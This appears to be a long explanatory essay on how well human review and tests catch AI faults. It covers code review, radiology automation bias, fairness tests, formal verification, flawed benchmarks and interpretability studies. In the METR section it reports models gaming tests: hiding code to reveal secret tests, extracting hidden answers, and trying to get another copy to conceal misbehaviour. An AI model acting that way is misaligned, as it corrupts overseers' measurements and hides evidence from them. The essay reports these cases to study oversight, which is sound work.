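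The company still merged almost the same share of pull requests, and the share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, also stayed almost flat. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It is decent evidence for that limited claim, because engineers would have had to undo much more code if the company had started releasing code that failed immediately and obviously. The merge rate adds little, because more lenient reviewers would keep it high whatever the quality of the code. Engineers revert a change only after they notice a fault and decide that reverting is the best remedy. Neither rate counts faults that nobody has found yet, such as security holes, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The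 link between changes and later bug fixes is also coarse, because the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files.

Human review became much thinner but the revert rate stayed flat, which also casts some doubt on the view that human review had been catching many serious faults. The old reviews may have caught few faults of the kind that lead to reverts. Automated review, which grew from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, may also have caught those faults instead, or more faults may now be going unnoticed in the code. The company's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment with planted faults could.

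The remaining human reviewers seem to have engaged with AI-written changes. After the company set its goal, these changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the extra attention may have gone into understanding the code rather than correcting it.

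Newman and colleagues heard similar complaints from reviewers. In their survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. Asked whether code review was more mentally tiring than before, 56% agreed and 24% disagreed. Some interviewees used to read a reliable colleague's work less closely than a beginner's. They could no longer use a colleague's reliability to decide where to look, because they couldn't tell how much of a change the colleague had written or even read.

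More hopefully, 71% of respondents to the same survey said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and purpose, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. People may be better placed to judge these things, as with plans. But some of the shift was forced on them, since interviewees also described changes too large to read and authors who could not say what a piece of code was for.

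Open-source projects show a milder version of the drop in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Changes traceable to AI typically received formal human review less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per line fell for both kinds of change. The comparison relies on traces left by AI tools, so the other group probably includes some AI-written changes.

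### How a machine's suggestion changes what people see

Workload cannot be the whole explanation, because people also miss faults in experiments where they have only a few dozen cases to judge. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Experimenters demonstrate it by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and comparing their answers with those they give when the advice is right or absent.

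In a well-known 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

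When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The system was fake, and its 12 errors in 40 cases would be a poor record for a real product. It's unclear which way this biases the result. Frequent errors give radiologists more reason to become suspicious, so when errors are rarer, radiologists might miss a larger share of them. On the other hand, the wrong suggestions may not have resembled a real system's mistakes.

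A team at the University of Nottingham has since used a commercial AI tool and its real mistakes. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the study, which appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined the mammograms without the AI, then again six weeks later with its marks on the images. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, the team's conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

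The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The second rate is the *q* that matters for a hospital using the tool, since its readers will see the AI's marks.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that when the AI had left a cancer unmarked, readers fixed their gaze on the image slightly less often and for slightly less time. This may partly explain why they missed more cancers. But the average fixation fell only from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, which seems too little to account for such a large loss in detection. Readers may also have looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw.

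By contrast, when the AI wrongly marked healthy breasts, readers gave the all-clear more often with the AI than without it (39% of the time, up from 21%). The AI attached a score to each mark, and in one published example the scores were only 10% and 35%. Low scores like these may have reassured readers about areas that would otherwise have worried them. The Nottingham team suggests that makers of these tools should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms on their own.

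This is bad news for automated trust tests, because a person checking a model that has passed is like a reader looking at an unmarked mammogram, with nothing to suggest where the fault might be. However, the study was a small pilot, and two thirds of its cases were cancers, a far higher share than readers see in screening. All the participants also read the cases unaided first, so the order could have affected the results.

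AI support can still improve a radiologist's overall results. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time on suspicious areas. This is compatible with the Nottingham result. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, including 7 of the 10 that an AI fails to mark. With the AI's help, the doctor finds 88 of the 90 it marks, but only 4 of the 10 it doesn't. The total rises from 80 to 92, but the doctor has become a weaker safeguard against the AI's misses.

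Experience seems to give reviewers some protection against AI errors, though not consistently. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which carried false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases as normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated the same share as normal with and without the AI. In a study from Milan, which AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* summarises, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. Wrong AI output clearly sways reviewers, but how much depends on the readers, the task and whether the error is a false mark or a missing one.

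### When a person and a machine do better together

An organisation choosing between a model alone and a model with a reviewer needs to count the reviewer's mistakes as well as the errors they catch. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

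Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Simple algebra helps to explain this. Suppose that an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person corrects a share *q* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *r* of its correct answers. Together they are right in a share

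*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

of cases. This is better than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*q* is greater than *ar*, or in other words if

*q* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If an AI is right 73% of the time, a reviewer must be about 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio rises to 19. As models improve, a reviewer whose ability to tell good answers from bad stays the same will eventually lower accuracy, unless they step in only when the evidence is very clear.

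Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two results from one group of researchers that show how much the task matters. In both cases, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the participants came from the same pool and used the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they did worse with the AI than it did by itself. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI was wrong on 27 of every 100 birds, and people had to fix at least 17 of those errors to reach 90 correct answers, so their *q* was at least 63%.

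The bird result is good evidence that people don't always defer to machines and sometimes catch their errors. It also suggests looking for reviewers who can do the task themselves. The participants could, so they had some basis for knowing when the AI was wrong. A developer approving code in an unfamiliar language is closer to the people judging hotel reviews. AI systems have improved a good deal since mid-2023, so more reviewers are probably in that position now than the average experiment in this set suggests.

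These experiments mostly measured overall accuracy, which treats all mistakes alike. A hospital or bank may reasonably accept a few more minor errors to catch one disaster, so a reviewer can be worth having even when combined accuracy falls, provided the reviewer does catch the disasters. The results from Anthropic's testers, who faced commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, give little reason to assume that reviewers will.

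Reviewers might do better if they found out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind these 106 experiments. Most were not designed to help participants learn, for instance by telling them the correct answers. Those that did give the answers showed somewhat better combined human–AI results. This finding is tentative because it comes from comparing separate studies rather than from assigning people to get feedback or not. It is plausible, though, because people who never hear about their misses can't learn what those misses have in common.

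### Measuring reviewers with planted faults

An organisation can plant faults to measure its own reviewers and give them this feedback. For example, a company might use a grading model to check its chatbot's answers before a person sees them. It could collect 40 bad answers that the grader had passed, mix them with 400 good ones and send them through the normal review queue over several weeks. If the reviewers reject 2 of the bad answers, *q* is about 5%, and if they reject 20, it is about 50%. Forty cases are enough to tell these two rates apart. The share of good answers they reject is the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic's study lacks.

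The bad answers used to test reviewers have to be ones that the automated test missed. Anthropic's testers refused commands that its check had blocked at nearly three times the rate of commands it had allowed, so using faults that the test already catches would overstate how well reviewers catch the ones it misses. The reviewers should also see whatever they normally see, including the test's verdict. If the researchers had tested the Nottingham readers only without the AI, the readers would have looked much better at catching what the AI missed.

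Telling reviewers that some faults are planted may make them more attentive than usual, which would distort a one-off measurement. The extra attention could benefit a company that plants faults all year, because reviewers then have a realistic chance of finding something in each batch. But the company must be able to remove every planted fault before it reaches a customer, and reviewing planted faults leaves less time for real outputs.

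A measurement of this kind would provide some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight. But it covers only the kinds of fault that someone already knows how to plant. A company can measure how often its reviewers notice a rude answer or a wrong price, but not how often they would notice a problem that nobody there has thought of, and catching such problems is much of the reason for having a person look.

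## What a constraint result shows, and when reading the record overturns it

Reviewers who look at outputs one by one are looking for faults in the model, but the test can also be faulty. It may have included too few cases or marked good work as wrong, and someone who checks what the result was based on may notice.

### From "pass" to the cases behind it

Suppose a bank runs its loan model on 100 women and 100 men, and the model approves 33 of the women and 40 of the men. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.825. The bank's minimum is 0.8, so the model passes.

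A manager who sees only the word "pass" knows that the ratio was at least 0.8. If she also sees the ratio, she knows that the margin was small. If she sees the counts as well, she can work out that approving 31 women instead of 33 would have lowered the ratio to 0.775, and the model would have failed.

She can also use the counts to work out how much of the result could be luck. The usual method takes the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of roughly

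√(1/33 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100) ≈ 0.188.

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e*^(1.96 × 0.188), or about 1.45, gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 1.19. The test results are therefore compatible with a model that approves women at little more than half the rate of men, and also with one that favours women.

More data narrows the interval, but slowly. If the model had approved 3,300 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio would still be 0.825 and the interval would run from 0.795 to 0.856, which includes values below the 0.8 limit. The bank would need about 14,000 people in each group for the whole interval to be above the limit.

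The bank could decide to pass a model only if the whole interval is above 0.8. But with 100 people in each group, a model that approved 40 women and 40 men would fail, because its interval starts at 0.71. A more lenient rule would accept unfair models at this sample size, so the bank has to decide whether that is worse than rejecting fair ones, or run a larger test.

The individual cases can change the picture again. Suppose the manager sorts them by type of loan:

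| | Women approved | Men approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 30 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 2.00 |
| Home loans | 3 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 0.15 |
| All loans | 33 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.825 |

The model passes overall but treats women much worse than men on home loans and much better on car loans. Luck is unlikely to explain the home loan result, since even on these small numbers the interval runs only from 0.05 to 0.46. A program could have computed this table if someone had set it to split the results by loan type. The manager adds the knowledge that home loans and car loans are different businesses. She has to be careful, though, because anyone who splits 200 cases in enough ways will eventually find a group that fails by chance.

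### Fairness requirements that conflict

The approval ratio is only one way to measure fairness. The bank might also want approved women and approved men to repay at the same rate, so that it holds both groups to the same standard. Or, among applicants who would repay, it might want to approve the same share of women as of men.

Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women would repay a loan. The model approves 60 men, of whom 54 repay, and 40 women, of whom 36 repay. In both groups, 90% of the approved applicants repay, and the model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay. It meets both requirements exactly, but its approval ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which fails.

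The bank can't fix this by approving eight more women. Only 40 women would repay, so at most 40 of the 48 approved women, or 83%, would repay, compared with 90% of the approved men. If the bank instead approved ten fewer men, and 90% of the remaining 50 repaid, the model would have approved 45 of the 60 men who would repay, or 75%, compared with 90% of the women who would repay.

In fact, no model can meet all three requirements here, however accurate it is. For each group,

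approval rate = (share of the group who would repay) × (share of those people the model approves) ÷ (share of approved people who repay).

If the second and third quantities are the same for women and men, dividing one approval rate by the other cancels them, so the ratio is always 40/60.

A conflict of this kind was behind the argument over COMPAS, the score that US courts used to predict new arrests. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, answered that the score predicted new arrests about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that when two groups have different rates of new arrests, an imperfect test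 cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across the groups.

So an inspector who sees "fairness: pass" should ask which requirement someone chose, and why. The choice may depend on why fewer women would repay. If employers in the area underpay women, the bank might put more weight on equal approval rates, whereas a regulator worried about people taking on debts they can't pay might put more weight on equal repayment. The inspector should also ask where the figures came from. The bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it has to estimate what share of good borrowers the model approves.

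### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification can, within limits, establish with certainty how a model behaves on inputs that were never tested. A test on 200 applicants can't do this for the 201st. A person writes down a region of inputs and a property the model should have there, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. The verifier may find a proof, find an input that breaks the property (a counterexample), or run out of time.

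A model with only one step of calculation is enough to show the method. Suppose income and debt are in units of $10,000, the model computes

score = max(0, 2 × income − debt) − 1,

and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 3. Many neural networks repeat the max(0, ...) step thousands or millions of times. The bank wants a proof that the model approves everyone with an income between 4 and 6 and a debt between 0 and 3. Twice the income lies between 8 and 12. After subtracting the debt, the result lies between 5 and 12. The max step changes nothing because all these values are positive, so the score lies between 4 and 11. The model therefore approves everyone in the region, including people with incomes and debts that no tester would have thought to try.

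If the bank extends the region to debts of 6, the lowest possible score falls to 1. The verifier can then return a counterexample, an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 6. A person can check it in a moment by running the model on that applicant.

Larger networks are harder to verify because simple ranges of this kind don't record how the numbers depend on one another. If income lies between 4 and 6, income minus income is 0, but a program that uses only the two ranges will calculate that it lies between −2 and 2. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove the property, even when it is true. Verifiers therefore use tighter bounds and split the region into smaller pieces, which can take a very long time.

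In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex and tested it on experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. By 2022, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. The difficulty of a proof also depends on more than the network's size. Some tasks on the image classifier involved proving that its label would stay the same if one pixel changed, which is much easier than proving the same for any small change to the whole image, as other tasks required.

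People can rarely check a long proof themselves, so they have to trust the verifier or a second program that checks its work. Their own judgment matters more in choosing the region and the property. One of the aircraft properties concerned cases where the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Somebody had to decide that "far away" meant about 56,000 feet, and the proof covers nothing closer. The bank's proof doesn't cover an applicant who earns $39,000. That proof would also hold if half the people in the region could not afford their loans, because it shows only that the model approves them.

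For a chatbot, even defining the region is difficult. The set of small changes to an image's pixels can be defined precisely, but nobody has a formula for every way of asking for help with a fraud. So companies' tests of language models mostly rely on examples, which may contain mistakes.

### Coding tests that rejected correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real report about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model can't see. The first group checks that the change solves the problem, and the second checks that the rest of the software still works. The change has to pass every test in both groups.

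OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a new human review of the benchmark's problems. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw any of them reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

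In 49 of the problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One report was a request for a drawing tool to read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't requested in the report. In one of these, the programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the model was given a description of only one but tested on all three.

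These were problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other 362 problems were sound, the share would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. Even then, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI found 31 of these among GPT-5.2's passes. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem statement did not explicitly require. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before answering, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter might have been added in about version 4.1 of the software. The model had apparently learned this from release notes in its training data. The test recorded a pass, but anyone who read the reasoning could see that the model had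 relied partly on memory.

OpenAI mostly used models to investigate this further. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model graded how much they revealed. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

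People had already inspected these problems once. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems to remove those with bad tests, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. The experts missed at least 82 flawed problems. The later review had more people check each problem, and those reviewers also knew that a capable model had kept failing on them. Problems that a model repeatedly and unexpectedly fails seem to be good ones for people to inspect.

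OpenAI's engineers also audited only problems that models failed. Such an audit will find tests that reject correct solutions, but it will miss tests that accept bad ones, because those produce passes. Correcting only the first kind of error would raise every model's score, whether or not the higher scores were accurate.

### Wrong answers in a mathematics test

Experts also wrote and checked FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that typically take a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer scores it as correct or incorrect. If the benchmark's own answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit.

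In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced a new version, for which Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

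Models and people both took part, but it's hard to tell how much each contributed. The final share was higher than the share flagged in May. People may have found errors that the AI had missed, or the AI may have flagged more after the notice, which Epoch published during its review. The AI clearly found many of the errors, in problems that expert mathematicians had already vetted.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the new version are higher across the board, while the ranking of the models is similar. A company that used the old scores to choose the better of two models therefore probably chose well, but a government that used them to judge how close AI had come to research mathematics would have underestimated its progress. On the hardest tier, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If each of those errors made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician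 would have scored 62%.

The case also weakens the idea that a benchmark can be trusted because experts made it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so at least one company had a strong interest in how models scored. Even so, the errors in 42% of the problems remained until the 2026 review.

### A model that cheats

The tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised a different problem, because people had to decide what counted as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model should complete half the time. METR runs a model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

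*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half. METR has few very long tasks, so a few runs on them can change *h* a lot for a strong model.

In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

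METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

A more careful reader couldn't remove the disagreement between these figures, because each measures something different. The lowest figure estimates how well the model does when only honest work earns credit. It may understate the model's skill, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The highest figure estimates how long a task the model can get past the grader by any means. It is a poor guide to useful work, but may be more relevant to someone worried about what the model will do when nobody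 is watching.

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol passes under METR's usual rule and fails under either of the others. Even under the usual rule, the 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the limit lies inside the margin of error, as it did for the bank. METR itself used other evidence, the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far beyond others of its time.

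At METR, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle the scores. In METR's November 2025 report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on GPT-5 went through 385 runs and flagged 27. People read those 27 and confirmed 14 as cheating. Marking those 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, as failures lowered the model's horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

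METR also had people read many of the runs that an earlier version of this model had failed. Some failures came from flawed tasks, whose instructions were ambiguous or required tools that the model lacked. Removing seven bad tasks raised the horizon again.

| How METR scored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | about 2 h 45 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven bad tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
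| Cheating counts as success | about 3 h 48 min |
| Cheating counts as success, seven bad tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min |

METR calls its removal of these tasks "a highly biased procedure" because METR investigated only failed runs. The same objection applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which also began with failures. METR's search for cheating has the opposite bias, because it looks for successes that shouldn't count. Checking both failures and successes is better than checking only one, but the remaining errors may not cancel out.

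None of the four figures changed METR's view that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of the kinds METR was studying. Reading the record was still worthwhile, because METR couldn't have known its view would hold until it worked out how much the figures changed.

A reader also depends on the record being complete and honest. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, because a company that detects and reports open misbehaviour would probably detect worse kinds too. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as they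 protect critical security systems.

The public also has to trust whoever read the record. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. But it adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

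### Standards that change as people read

METR could at least say in advance that cheating was against the rules, but people often don't know what their rules are until they have read some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were using a tool to build automated checks for a language model's outputs. The tool suggested criteria, asked the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and then chose the checks that agreed best with those grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what the criteria should be, so they kept changing them. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

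Suppose a shop wants its chatbot to be polite, accurate and brief. The manager reads an answer that tells a customer, in one polite, accurate line, that her late husband's order cannot be refunded. The manager now wants to add a fourth requirement and thinks some answers should be longer. If the shop had written an automated test for the original three requirements and never read an answer, the test would have kept rewarding brevity.

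Changing the standard in this way can add something the test lacked, but it can also be abused. A developer whose model has just failed can read the failures, decide they weren't really failures, and relax the standard. The new score doesn't show whether the developer learned something the test had missed or just wanted the model to pass.

When the shop changes its standard, it can take some simple precautions. It can regrade the old answers so that one score doesn't mix two standards, then test the model on new answers that nobody had read when the standard changed. It can also publish the results under both standards, as METR did with its different treatments of cheating, so that outsiders can judge how much the change mattered.

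More recent practice allows for some unexpected kinds of cheating. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every record, so it uses language models to search for cheating. Its scoring guide for them lists the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, but also has a category for anything else and a separate flag for solutions that the test's makers did not intend. NIST also recommends reading the records again whenever a new model takes an old test, since it may find new ways to cheat.

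Another approach is to leave some of the standard unwritten and have someone judge the work as a whole. That person can object to a problem that no test covered. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work this way than when an algorithm scored it. Judging the whole takes more time and is less consistent. Trained reviewers grade solutions this way in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive.

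### How many records to read

A company that can't read everything has to read a sample. Suppose it picks 300 records at random, a person reads them all and finds no fault. If the true share of faulty records is *p*, the probability of drawing 300 sound ones is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

So the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its records are faulty. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records read, as long as the sample is large and contains no faults. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would have to read about 3,000 records and find no faults.

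If a chatbot answers a million questions a month, allowing one per cent of its answers to be bad means allowing 10,000 bad answers. That might be tolerable for clumsy wording, but not for dangerous medical advice.

The calculation assumes that the reader notices every fault. If the reader catches only a share *d* of them, a faulty record turns up with probability *dp* instead of *p*, and the limit becomes roughly

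*p* ≈ 3 / (300 × *d*).

Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. That rate comes from a different task, but a reader who did no better would leave the company with a limit of about 7%. Getting back to 1% would take more than 2,000 clean records, and fatigue might lower the reader's detection rate further before then. The company's money may be better spent on testing the reader with planted faults than on a larger sample.

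The limit also depends on choosing the records at random. OpenAI chose problems that its model failed, and METR's reviewers read runs that a monitor had flagged. Both methods find more faults per hour than random reading, but neither gives a limit on the faults in the unread records. METR's monitor had caught 95% of the known cases of cheating by earlier models, but a new model may cheat in ways they did not.

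A good plan is to read all the flagged records and a random sample of the rest. In METR's check of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the monitor left 358 runs unflagged. If careful readers had read a random 100 of them and found no cheating, METR could have been about 95% confident that the 358 contained at most nine cases. Even nine might have mattered, since 14 cases had moved the time horizon by an hour. METR could then have decided whether to spend another week reading.

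## Whether people can use the parameters of a small model

The parameters of a small model contain more information than a record of its past behavior, because they determine its output for every possible input, not only the inputs someone has already tried. If people can find faults by reading parameters at all, they should be able to do it with a model whose parameters fit on one line.

### A price model on one line

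An invented model estimates the price of a flat from two features:

price = $40,000 × bedrooms + $300 × square feet − $20,000.

For a flat with two bedrooms and 900 square feet, the prediction is $80,000 + $270,000 − $20,000, or $330,000. Anyone who can do this sum can work out the model's prediction for any flat without running the model. Researchers call this property simulatability.

The formula also applies to kinds of flats that nobody has tested the model on. Each bedroom adds $40,000 whatever the size of the flat, so splitting the single bedroom of a 500-square-foot flat into four tiny ones would raise the predicted price by $120,000. No sensible buyer would pay that much extra for the change. The model could pass an automated test that used only ordinary flats, but a reader can see the problem in the formula.

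*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that correlated features, which tend to change together, can make linear models harder to interpret. A coefficient gives the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same. If the price model also included the total number of rooms, that feature might get a negative coefficient because the formula already includes the number of bedrooms. A reader who saw only this coefficient might think the model was wrong.

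*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that people worked through a model's individual predictions more slowly and less accurately as the number of operations grew.

### Apartment prices with and without the coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people do with visible coefficients. They ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, whom they recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. One group worked without a model. The other four had a model that used either two features or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The two-feature model was

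price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, and their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one test apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. The groups with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments each had one bedroom and an unusual number of bathrooms, two in one and three in the other. The model priced the three-bathroom apartment, which had only 726 square feet, at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment.

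People who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. But people who saw eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw none.

Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow its good advice more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. Participants who saw two coefficients strayed from their model's predictions about as far as those who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, although they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

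Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, where they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who hadn't seen them. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the prediction. This apartment was real and had sold for $649,000, a little over half of the $1.19 million that the two-feature model predicted. People with a model corrected part of its error, but people with no model came closer to the true price.

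The researchers then divided the prices by ten, to bring them near the American average, and repeated the experiment with 750 new people. The results were nearly the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was probably not the cause.

### Why a visible formula could hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is information overload, because a person busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own final estimate. People who saw two coefficients could correctly work out the model's inflated price. People who saw none guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. Simulating the model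 well may therefore have given people a worse starting point for their own estimates.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far advice moves people. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The measure was

weight of advice = (change in the person's estimate) ÷ (distance from the first estimate to the model's prediction).

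Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model gave its advice no significantly greater weight than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. This time, though, seeing coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's predictions for the strange apartments. They may have noticed the odd layouts while making their own estimates, before they saw the model's. Strigini and colleagues also preferred that doctors reading X-rays make their own judgment before seeing the computer's advice.

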